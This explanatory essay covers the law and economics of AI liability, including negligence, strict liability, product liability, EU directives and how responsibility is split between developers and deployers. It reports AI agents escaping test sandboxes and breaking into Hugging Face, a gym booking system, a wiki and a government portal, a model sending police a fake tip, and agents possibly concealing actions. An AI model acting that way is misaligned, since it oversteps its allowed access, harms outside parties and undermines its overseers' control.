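# Whether liability on AI developers and deployers can push them toward aligned systems

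## How liability is meant to make a company careful

AI liability is the body of law that determines when a company must pay for harm caused by its artificial intelligence systems. It applies to developers, which train AI models, and to deployers, the companies or people that use a model in a product or task. It compensates the injured and gives companies a financial reason to prevent injuries. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) points out that ordinary insurance compensates victims much more cheaply, whereas lawsuits cost a dollar or more in administration for every dollar that reaches a victim. If liability is worth that cost, it is largely because companies behave differently when they expect to pay for harm.

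Liability for AI is meant to make companies spend more on alignment and oversight. Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its developers and users intend, without harmful aims or behaviour of its own. Oversight is the testing, monitoring and human checking a company uses to detect and correct what its AI systems do. Both cost money and can delay a release, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

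### The Hugging Face breach

According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that one of its models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the model as an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. The agent got out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it away from other people's computers.

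Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing capacity and the full records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. Four days later, Delangue told CNN that he did not want to sue. He said his company had about 200 people and did not necessarily have the legal resources or the will to sue, according to Novak (2026) in *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*.

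Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September, seeking a court order (an injunction) against further unauthorised access. Its founder said he hopes such an order would push the whole industry to change how it develops agents (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed his own suit on 16 November. It seeks an end to the practices it challenges, the return of money that people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

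The effect of a payment is less obvious. Bonta alleges that OpenAI officials told his office of more than 80 occasions when the company lost control of its agents during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, one five-hundredth of what Delangue asked for. A court could well count differently, and an order restricting how OpenAI tests its models might cost the company far more than the penalties. OpenAI says it strengthened safeguards across its research systems before any court had ruled. Nobody outside the company can easily tell how much of that work was driven by fear of liability, and how much by embarrassment or the engineers' own alarm.

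### What a victim can claim

A company like Hugging Face would normally sue under tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury. What it would have to prove depends on the rule the court applies. Under negligence, a company is liable only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care, so Hugging Face would have to show, for instance, that OpenAI built its test environment carelessly. Under strict liability, a company is liable for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care, so Hugging Face would only have to prove that OpenAI's agent did the damage.

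A successful plaintiff receives compensatory damages, which cover the loss, in this case the cost of repairing systems and of the staff time spent on the response. A court may also award punitive damages to punish or deter.

All of this is civil liability, where a private party or a public authority brings the case and the defendant risks a payment or an order. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes an offence, and a conviction can lead to a fine or, for a person, prison. Delangue called the breach a crime, though at the end of July Novak saw no indication that OpenAI would face a criminal investigation.

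OpenAI both developed and deployed the agent that got into Hugging Face, which makes that case simpler than many. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a smaller case from Australia, in which a man left it to his AI agent to get him into a full gym class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed a stranger from the class. In a case like that, the model's developer, the company that built the agent and the user may all be different parties, and each can blame the others.

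### The standard model of care

The usual economic account of how liability works treats care as something a company buys. Let *x* be what the company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *H* the size of the harm. The cost to society as a whole is then

*x* + *p*(*x*)*H*,

that is, the cost of care plus the harm to expect on average. The best level of care, written *x*\*, is the one that makes this sum smallest. At that point the last dollar spent on care removes exactly one dollar of expected harm (in calculus, −*p*′(*x*\*)*H* = 1). Spending less leaves cheap precautions unused, and spending more costs more than it saves.

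Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) illustrates this with an accident that causes a loss of 100. The table uses his figures, which can be read as millions of dollars, and adds what the company would pay under each legal rule. Under negligence, the court is assumed to require moderate care.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Company's cost, no liability | Company's cost, strict liability | Company's cost, negligence |
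|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 3 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 6 | 14 | 6 |

Moderate care is best for society, with a total cost of 13. High care would prevent more accidents, but it costs 3 more and reduces expected harm by only 2. If the loss were 200 instead of 100, high care would be best, with a total of 22 against 23 for moderate care. The more damage an AI system could do, the more care this reasoning supports. A company that bears none of the harm considers only the cost of care, so its cheapest option is to take none. Compared with moderate care, this saves the company 3 and leaves other people with an extra 5 of expected harm.

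More realistically, a company expects to pay only a share *s* of the harm. Moderate care then costs it 3 + 10*s* and no care costs it 15*s*, so moderate care is cheaper only when *s* is above 60 per cent. Below that, the company takes no care. The drop is sudden because the example has only three levels of care. If care could vary continuously, the company would still cut back, but gradually.

Liability matters most when the victim is not a customer. Customers who know that a product is risky will pay less for it, which gives the seller a reason to make it safer even if no one can sue. Hugging Face was not buying the agent that broke into it, so it could not push for a safer one by paying less. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, treats it as the central problem with advanced AI because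 developers create risks that other people bear. The "no liability" column is still too pessimistic about real companies, since reputation and conscience also lead them to take some care, and the practical question is how much more liability would add.

### Two rules that reach the same level of care

Strict liability is the most direct solution. The company pays for its care and for all the harm, so its costs equal society's (13 at moderate care, compared with 15 and 14 at the other levels), and the level of care that minimizes its own costs also minimizes society's.

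Under a negligence rule, a company is liable for an accident only if it took less than reasonable care. If the court sets that standard at *x*\*, here the moderate level, a company that meets it spends 3 on care and owes nothing if an accident happens anyway. A company that falls short saves 3 but faces an expected bill of 15. Companies have no reason to exceed the standard, because meeting it is enough to avoid liability. The economist J. P. Brown proved in 1973 that both strict liability and negligence lead to the best level of care.

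However, the two rules require courts to establish very different things. Under strict liability, the judge has to establish the harm and who caused it. Under negligence, the judge must also determine how much care the company took and how much it should have taken, which requires knowing how the chance of an accident falls as spending on care rises. Nobody has reliable estimates of this for AI agents. If courts misjudge the standard or the company's conduct, companies will choose the wrong level of care, and may take too much to protect themselves against a mistaken verdict. Neither rule clearly has lower legal costs, because strict liability probably brings more cases, while negligence makes each case more expensive to argue.

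For alignment there is a further difference, and it seems to me to be missing from the simple table.

A court can hardly find a company careless for failing to invent a technique that does not yet exist. Weil therefore argues that negligence would only make developers adopt well-established safety practices, while strict liability would also reward them for finding new ones, because they save money by avoiding accidents. Shavell argues more generally that negligence fails to control any conduct that is hard to include in the standard of care, and gives research and development as an example. Much alignment work is research of this kind. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers they see as socially useful, but he thinks negligence can still push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

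### Care and activity

Care is how safely a company acts, and activity is how much it does. A driver who takes each bend slowly can still cause more accidents by driving twice as many miles. For an AI company, activity might be the number of agents it runs or risky tests it carries out.

Shavell's 1980 paper *Strict Liability versus Negligence* explains why the two rules differ here. If each row of the table describes a single test of an agent, a careful company under strict liability pays 13 per test on average and runs only the tests that are worth more than 13 to it. Under negligence, the careful company pays 3 and the victims bear the remaining 10 of expected harm. It will therefore run a test worth 8 to it, at a net loss to society of 5. This loss grows with the harm that remains after reasonable care, and nobody knows how large that harm is for AI agents.

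The same numbers also support an argument against strict liability. Suppose the test worth 8 to the company also produces knowledge worth 6 to everyone else. Its full value is 14, more than its full cost of 13, yet a strictly liable company would cancel it. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) worry in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that strict liability could hold back useful innovation in this way, because developers do not collect all the benefits they create. Weil answers that governments should subsidise those benefits directly instead of letting developers push their risks onto others. A subsidy of 6 would lead the company to run the test, but someone would first have to work out that the knowledge is worth 6, which is probably no easier than estimating the risk.

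Victims can take care too, for example by securing their own systems. They would have little reason to take care if strict liability always compensated them fully, so the rule usually allows the defence that the victim was careless. Even so, no liability rule gets both sides to choose the right level of both care and activity. Dari Mattiacci and Parisi, in *The Economics of Tort Law*, think it is impossible to give every party perfect incentives, so lawmakers must choose among imperfect rules.

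### From a harm to a decision

These results depend on idealised assumptions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists them: actors are uninsured, perfectly rational and perfectly informed, markets don't fail, and courts work as they should. AI companies, however, race one another for customers, and their founders may be overconfident. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that the companies keenest to release models may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. The threat of damages does little to deter a company that believes it will never have to pay them.

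For liability to make a company careful, someone also has to sue. A victim decides whether to sue by comparing its own legal costs with its likely winnings, without considering the safety of future victims. In Shavell's example, a company could prevent a harm for a hundredth of what the harm costs, but a lawsuit would cost the victim more than the harm did, so no one sues and the company never takes the precaution. Hugging Face's reluctance to sue shows that even a well-known technology company may prefer to negotiate.

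Once there is a claim, five things have to go right before it produces safer AI:

1. Someone must trace the harm to a particular AI system, which a person whose bank login was stolen with the help of AI may never manage.
2. A court must assign the harm to the company, or the company must expect that it would and settle.
3. The company must be able to pay, because the threat of a bill larger than its assets has no more force than the threat of losing those assets.
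4. The cost must reach the people who decide on testing and release dates, and not stop with an insurer or with shareholders who have no say in either.
5. Those people must respond with alignment and oversight work and not with something cheaper, such as keeping fewer records of the risks they find.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) named two of these weak points, the inability to pay and the chance of escaping suit, among the main considerations in choosing between liability and regulation. Modest losses at each step compound quickly. Suppose that tracing, assignment, payment and the passage of the cost to the decision-makers each let through 80 per cent of the expected bill. Only about 41 per cent then reaches the decision-makers. This is well under the 60 per cent at which moderate care became worthwhile in the example, so the company goes back to taking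 none.

Courts could make up for some of this by raising damages. If a company pays for only a fraction *q* of the harm it causes, multiplying each award by 1/*q* restores the full expected cost. If tracing and assignment each succeed 80 per cent of the time, *q* is 0.64, and a court would award about 156 for a loss of 100. But higher damages have no effect on a company that has run out of money, and they increase the gain from hiding evidence.

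## When the law makes an AI company pay for harm

In the United States, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Other rules may apply, and legislatures are considering more, but for now most people harmed by an AI model would have to start with a negligence claim. The plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty to take care, that it failed to take care (breach), that this failure caused the harm (causation), and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates (damage). Judges developed these four elements for human conduct, and all of them are harder to show when a model did something nobody told it to do.

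### What a plaintiff must prove

Everyone has a general duty not to injure people or damage their property through carelessness, but courts recognise a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss or emotional distress only in narrow circumstances. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly audited a company's books, and a lender who relied on the audit lost money. The lender recovered nothing because it had no special relationship with the accountants. By the same reasoning, if a developer carelessly releases a sales agent that defrauds a stranger, the stranger has no negligence claim against the developer. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a stock trader whose parrot escapes and squawks market tips. The trader is not liable to people who lose money by acting on the tips.

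Another of his examples closely resembles the Hugging Face breach. A model repeatedly gets into a company's online database. It destroys nothing, but the company spends a lot of money investigating and protecting itself. He writes that tort law gives no redress for this. Hugging Face might therefore struggle to recover the cost of its staff's time unless it could show that OpenAI's agent also damaged its systems or data.

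To close these gaps, Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a new duty for developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a human did them. He finds some support in a 2023 decision by New York's highest court, which let a foundation sue an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee who committed fraud. The loss was purely financial, but the bank knew or should have known that the employee was a risk. Developers have had similar warnings, since researchers have seen models deceive people in tests.

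Breach raises a different problem, because someone has to determine what a careful developer would have done. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball (2025) says software companies have mostly escaped tort liability partly because lawyers have struggled to define a standard of care for writing software. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier thinks relying on existing tort law would be premature because the norms of AI are still so new, but Weil (2025) disputes this in *The Case for AI Liability*. Plaintiffs also need expert witnesses, but many of the people who understand frontier models, the most capable ones, used to work for the developers, and some probably still own shares in them. Others depend on the developers for access to their models.

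A court can look for carelessness even when a model is opaque, by examining what the company tested, what it knew and why it went ahead. Similarly, courts don't need to know how an employee's brain works to decide whether the employer was careless in hiring them.

Causation is harder to prove. A plaintiff who proves that a developer skipped a safety test must also prove that the test would have revealed the problem and led the developer to fix the model or hold it back. Weil considers this a serious barrier, since nobody can trace the behaviour back through the model. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when the carelessness is clear. In a 1962 case, a sailor fell overboard, and the crew noticed he was missing more than five hours after anyone had last seen him. The captain did not try to rescue him. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved him, but the appeals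 court made the shipping company pay full damages. This leniency usually depends on strong evidence of breach, so it is little help to a plaintiff who cannot show what the developer did wrong.

### The malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" to address the problem of proving breach. If a plaintiff shows that a model has clearly malfunctioned, for example by urging a user to commit suicide, the case could go to a jury without other evidence that the developer was careless, and the jury could decide either way. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care. Both versions extend an old doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that carelessness ordinarily causes.

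The rule depends on what counts as a malfunction, and he offers several possible tests:

- The behaviour would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a human did it.
- It violates a clear expectation of safety that society has.
- It goes against the developer's own specific intentions for the model, or against intentions that any careful developer would have had.

The Hugging Face breach probably meets the first test, since a person who broke into another company's computers would be committing a crime. OpenAI could still try to persuade the jury that its sandbox was reasonable. A plausible but mistaken medical diagnosis would probably not be a malfunction, because careful doctors make such mistakes too.

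The developer's-intentions test matters most for alignment. A model that acts against its developer's intentions is misaligned by definition, so this version of the rule would make misalignment evidence of negligence. Developers could not easily avoid the test by keeping their intentions vague, because it also covers the intentions they should have had. But the whole rule is still a proposal, and a developer planning a release today cannot assume that a court will adopt it.

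### Products, explosives and employees

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm caused by defective products. When one item comes out of the factory wrong, such as a cracked bottle, liability is strict, meaning the manufacturer pays no matter how careful it was. A harmful tendency in an AI model is usually present in every copy, so it is more like a design fault. Ball explains that for design faults, influential 1998 guidance from the American Law Institute calls for weighing a product's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence. Some states use a stricter test, which asks whether the product was less safe than consumers expect.

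The law is also unsettled on whether a model is a product. In a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal trial judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that Character.AI's chatbot was a product. But product liability covers only products that someone sells or otherwise distributes commercially, and Ramakrishnan lists several dangerous situations that fall outside it. A thief may steal a poorly guarded model, or a developer may give one away without a commercial motive. A developer may also use a model only inside the company, as OpenAI was doing when its agent got into Hugging Face. Negligence covers all of these, at least when the harm is physical.

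Product liability can also direct a jury's attention to a product's design when the fault lies elsewhere. If a developer's staff miss signs that a user is preparing a cyberattack, the mistake is in the monitoring, and a safer design for the model may not exist. The focus on consumers' expectations can also make it harder for bystanders to win claims. A US appeals court rejected a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer after someone turned its product into a weapon, because the plaintiff could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect.

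Weil wants frontier AI to be subject to strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. As Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?*, if you use dynamite or keep a tiger, you pay for the injuries it causes even if you were careful. Under the American Law Institute's current test, an activity qualifies if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when people take reasonable care. Weil argues that training and deploying frontier models is clearly uncommon because it takes enormous computing power, so the main dispute is over the size of the risk.

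That seems right for training. It is less convincing for deployment, now that Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines are using AI agents, as Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to more developers, which would weaken the argument further. He adds that courts have generally refused to apply this rule to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them. A legislature could ignore both points, but it would still have to say which capabilities count. A model that can attack a power grid by itself presumably would count. It is much less clear whether a model that can find weaknesses in sophisticated code, or only in simple code, should.

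The last option is vicarious liability, under which an employer pays for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. If the law treated an AI agent like an employee, the company behind it would have to pay when the agent defrauded someone in the course of its work. This would cover some harms that negligence law misses, but employers are not normally liable for what employees do for their own purposes. The company might not have to pay if an agent sent to buy party supplies defrauded a stranger in an unrelated conversation.

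To hold a developer vicariously liable for negligence, a court would have to judge the model's own conduct, with odd results. Suppose a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If it made this up, its conduct looks negligent. If it took the answer from a faulty database that the developer supplied, its conduct may have been reasonable, and the developer would then escape vicarious liability for the error.

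### Ramakrishnan against Weil

Weil accepts that AI benefits people who do not pay for it, but thinks governments should reward those benefits with subsidies. Ramakrishnan replies that a subsidy would have to be impossibly precise. For example, a developer might have to decide how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. The answers help most people, but a few will use them to harm themselves. If the developer has to pay for every such injury, it has a strong reason to make the model refuse too often. A general subsidy for AI development would not change this, because the developer would receive it whether or not the model answered. Under negligence, the developer pays only if providing the information was unreasonable.

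Weil thinks strict liability would discourage a project only when its risks exceeded its expected benefits. He argues that if developers can make their systems much safer without making them much less useful, the threat of liability would mostly lead them to do so.

Who is right depends on how much usefulness a developer must give up to prevent a given amount of harm, and this surely varies. The loss may be large for medical questions, since the same sentence helps one reader and harms another. It is probably much smaller for an agent that breaks out of a test environment, because nobody needs an agent that does this. Ramakrishnan's argument is therefore strong for models that answer questions or write code on request, but weaker for agents that do damage on their own initiative, which is the main problem alignment tries to solve.

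Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about harm that nobody knows how to prevent. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that negligence law is useless against behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because there is no precaution the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court took a similar view of drugs in 2014, when it ruled that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. The AI companies in Ramakrishnan's research all defended themselves by saying they had taken reasonable precautions. He found none that had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

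This reply also answers part of Weil's argument about research, that negligence gives developers no reason to invent new safety techniques. If courts would find it negligent to release a model that nobody can make safe, developers have a reason to work out how to make it safe, because they could then sell it. The strength of this incentive depends on how willing courts are to rule that a company should not have released a model at all. Judges sometimes refuse to let a jury decide whether simply making a product was negligent, and a developer might reasonably bet that they would refuse again.

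In practice the two positions are closer than they sound. The malfunction rule would make negligence similar to strict liability in the worst cases, and Ramakrishnan is open to strict product liability for egregious malfunctions. One of his remaining objections is that he thinks negligence gives better incentives when harms exceed a company's assets. He has also become less confident in tort law as a whole. In 2024 he called it the best way to regulate AI, but he now thinks developers need independent checks before any harm happens, because dangerous capabilities are emerging.

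### The law in the United States

The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules, though it has not decided which kind of liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety was to make creators liable for what they build (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. On 9 October, shortly after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing, the White House's new AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Eastland notes that the task force did not say what would happen to companies that disobeyed.

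Legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted by itself. Few precedents establish how careful a developer has to be, or how to divide the blame between it and the business using the model. Stanciuc reports that Weil fears an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible. This is compatible with Ramakrishnan's view that negligence covers the whole field, because negligence only reaches companies that were careless, and even then it often excludes financial loss.

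Congress is considering several changes, including a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy on models' hacking abilities and Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act. As of mid-September, a broader draft from Senate negotiators would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of some unsafe models, although the company could challenge the decision in court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

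The same draft would override state AI laws, which could matter more for victims than the new duty. US tort law is mostly state law, so a broad override might remove claims people already have. A narrow one might affect only statutes written specifically for AI. The negotiators had published no text by 14 September, so it was unclear how broad the override would be, or whether an injured person could sue a company for breaching the new duty.

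Some states are moving in the other direction. California already bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. In New Jersey, Assembly Bill A5607 would expressly make chatbots subject to product liability claims. Legislators introduced it on 5 October, and a committee approved it two weeks later and sent it to another, according to The National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. The article describes this as strict liability, but if New Jersey courts judge a chatbot's design by weighing risks against benefits, plaintiffs may still have to argue about something close to reasonable care. The bill would also do little about agents that a company runs only for itself.

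### The law in Europe

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the summaries its AI writes above search results. Google had argued that users could check the information themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities", as Schneier (2026) recounts in *AI and Liability*. It treated them as the company's own statements. In the US, Section 230, a 1996 law, protects internet companies from liability for what other people post, but it is much harder to invoke for text that their own systems write.

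If the ruling stands, Google will have a strong reason to make its summaries more accurate. Schneier cites tests that found mistakes in about 10 per cent of them and calculates that this comes to 16,000 faulty summaries a second. That figure must be too high, since it assumes that every Google search produces a summary. He accepts that most of the errors are harmless, but even a tiny harmful share could produce many claims. Google could also respond by showing fewer summaries, which would reduce its liability without making the model more reliable.

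The larger change in Europe is the revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024. It replaces a 1985 directive and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect, so a bystander does not have to rely on what the buyer expected.

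The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume one if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. This second rule closely resembles the one Ramakrishnan proposes for the US. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

Only individuals can claim, so a company such as Hugging Face could not. Claims are limited to death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exclusions for property and data used for professional purposes. A company being sued also has a defence if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. Countries can restrict this defence, but where it applies, it brings back Weil's problem of dangerous behaviour that nobody could foresee.

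The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law. A directive does not normally bind private companies until a country has written it into law, so a victim in a country that misses the deadline would generally have to rely on the existing national rules. The same model could then carry different legal risks in different countries.

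A second measure, the AI Liability Directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people who sue for carelessness. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses, and individuals with purely financial losses, therefore still depend on each country's ordinary law.

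### Harms outside any likely claim

Some harms have no identifiable victim with a loss a court could measure. Weil's examples are political disinformation and election interference. Other harms are too many steps removed from the company's actions. In his example, Meta publishes a model and Chinese developers learn from it, then OpenAI feels pressure to hurry and releases something dangerous. No court would make Meta pay for that harm, although its decision contributed to it.

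Negligence law also leaves victims uncompensated when a company causes harm despite taking reasonable care. This could include harm done with a model that a foreign government has stolen, because a court is unlikely to find a company negligent for failing to prevent a theft it could not have stopped. Weil doubts that AI companies can keep out state hackers.

US product liability does not cover harm from models that a company uses only internally, because nobody has sold or distributed them. Negligence law does, so anyone such a model physically injures could sue. Someone who loses only money probably could not, unless courts accept a new duty like the one Ramakrishnan proposes. Ramakrishnan writes that many people inside and outside the industry expect some of the most serious risks to come from internal use, as companies hand more of their AI research to the models.

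## How responsibility is divided between developers and deployers

When an AI system injures someone, the developer, the deployer or both may have to pay. Each controls different precautions. The developer chooses the training data and decides how thoroughly to test the model. The deployer decides what to use the model for, which accounts and files it can reach, and whether a person checks its work. If an airline's AI agent sends refunds to a fraudster, better training might have made the agent more likely to detect the fraud, but the airline could also have capped the refunds the agent could make without approval. If only one of them is liable, the other may have little reason to take the precautions it controls.

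### What contracts can change

In a standard economic argument, the legal split hardly matters because the developer and deployer can shift the cost between them by contract. Suppose a deployer's use of a model creates $10 of expected harm, which the developer could prevent by spending $4 and the deployer by spending $7. If the developer is liable, it spends the $4. If the deployer is liable, it can offer the developer $5 for a safer model, which saves the deployer $2 and earns the developer $1. The developer prevents the harm either way, and the law only affects which company ends up richer.

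This works only if the deployer has enough money. If it expects to pay only 3 of the 10 before going bankrupt, it will offer at most 3, and nobody will take the precaution. For the same reason, its promise to cover the developer's losses (an indemnity) is worth no more than its assets.

A start-up's weak bargaining power need not remove a large developer's incentive to make its model safer. The start-up may have to accept the developer's standard terms and a bad price, but the developer still gains from improving safety if the start-up will pay more for a safer model. That incentive weakens when the start-up doesn't understand the risk it is accepting or can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

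Strangers such as Hugging Face are a bigger problem, because they have no contract with either the developer or the deployer. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists similar incidents: OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki to use as a message board and got into an Australian government Medicare portal, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies during testing. A developer and a deployer can settle by contract which of them pays a stranger's claim, but if the law gives the stranger no claim, the developer and deployer have no cost to bargain over.

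Some developers already try to shift responsibility to customers through their terms. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) points out that these terms warn that the models make mistakes and tell users to verify the answers. Such disclaimers may reduce a developer's liability, but only within limits. Google's argument that users could check its summaries failed in the German case Schneier described, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive does not let companies limit their liability to victims by contract.

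Microsoft moved the cost in the other direction in 2023, when it promised to protect paying customers from copyright claims over its AI software's output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise attracts customers and also commits the company to avoiding infringement, because the company would have to pay for it. However, a copyright pledge doesn't protect a customer whose AI agent breaks into someone's computer.

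### When the deployer can check the answer

De Chiara and colleagues' paper mainly models hallucinations, the plausible but false answers AI systems sometimes give. The deployer (which the paper calls the operator) is an expert, such as a doctor choosing between a safe treatment and a risky one. The risky treatment is worth *V* to the doctor, but with probability *q* it harms the patient, causing a loss *H* larger than *V*. The doctor then also suffers a loss *d* from damaged reputation and distress.

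The doctor can buy advice from an AI system. With probability *p* the system is reliable and its advice is correct. Otherwise it is hallucinating, and the advice is no better than a coin toss. The advice is therefore right with probability (1 + *p*)/2. Events happen in this order:

1. The developer decides how much to spend on raising *p* above a baseline that everyone knows, and sets a price. The doctor sees the price but not the spending.
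2. The doctor decides whether to buy the system and, if so, receives its advice.
3. The doctor can pay *k* to check the advice. A check exposes a hallucination with probability *m*.
4. The doctor chooses a treatment.

If the doctor is liable for the patient's loss, he bears the full loss from a bad decision and checks the AI's advice whenever checking is worthwhile. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it won't have to pay for the harm and can't charge more for an improvement the doctor can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the doctor can pass the patient's loss to the developer by following the AI's advice. A doctor with little reputation at stake will follow any favourable advice without checking it. One with more at stake may check too little or too much, or avoid a system he would have used if he were liable himself.

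The paper illustrates this with *V* = 4, *d* = 4, *H* = 20, *q* = 0.3, *m* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.2. With these values and the paper's assumed cost of improving accuracy, the formulas give the results below. The joint gain, which the paper uses to measure social welfare, is what the doctor and the developer earn together after paying for all harm.

| Baseline reliability | Who is liable | Reliability after investment | Does the doctor check? | Chance of harm | Joint gain |
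|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Doctor | 50% | Yes | 1.5% | 1.12 |
| 50% | Developer | 63% | No | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 80% | Doctor | 80% | Yes | 0.6% | 2.04 |
| 80% | Developer | 89% | No | 1.6% | 2.19 |

With these numbers, it is better to make the doctor liable when baseline reliability is below about 65 per cent, and the developer liable when it is above that.

De Chiara and colleagues prove that deployer liability can work better than developer liability only if it makes the deployer check. A liable developer can keep an unreliable system off the market by pricing it too high for deployers to buy, which reduces the danger of reckless use. If nobody checks under either rule, the main remaining difference is that only a liable developer invests in accuracy.

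A higher joint gain does not necessarily mean less harm, though. At a baseline of 80 per cent, developer liability has the higher gain but more than twice the chance of harm. Its gain is higher because doctors who don't check also go ahead with more of the risky treatments that succeed. Someone who cares mainly about preventing harm would keep the doctor liable for longer than the paper's criterion implies. But even under doctor liability, the chance of harm jumps from about 0.3 to 1.6 per cent when baseline reliability rises past about 89 per cent, because checking is no longer worthwhile and the doctor stops.

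Better checking by doctors can also weaken the developer's incentive to improve accuracy. If the developer is liable but expects doctors to catch most hallucinations, it expects to pay less in damages and may invest less in accuracy than it should.

One compromise is to make the doctor liable unless he checked the system's output, and the developer liable if he did. This encourages checking, sometimes too much, since a doctor may check only to avoid liability. A court would also have to establish that he checked, and in some cases what he found. And if the system is so reliable that nobody checks it, the developer escapes liability and stops investing.

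Senator Cynthia Lummis has proposed something close to deployer liability for professional work. Her bill would hold licensed professionals responsible for the advice they give with AI's help, while leaving developers liable if they act recklessly, according to NBC News. By the logic of this model, her approach suits tools whose answers a doctor or lawyer can readily check, but it suits AI agents less well. A doctor reads one recommendation at a time, but an agent may take thousands of actions overnight, and a misaligned one might conceal some of them. Checking then takes a lot of work and catches little, which strengthens the case for developer liability.

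If the doctor can see how accurate the system is, however, he will pay more for a better one, and deployer liability will produce the right amount of both checking and investment. Trustworthy public testing could therefore partly replace lawsuits against developers, provided that deployers can afford to pay for the harm.

### One provider and many customers

The doctor's developer has one customer, but the provider in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) sells access to its model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency alone bears the cost in the basic version of the analysis. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete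 for customers.

An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*.

Here *n* is the amount of safety data the provider uses and *k* is the amount the agency adds. The exponent *ρ* is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful for the agency's particular task. More data reduces the accident costs represented by *b*, at a rate that depends on *β*. The remaining cost, *a*, includes accidents that no amount of data would prevent.

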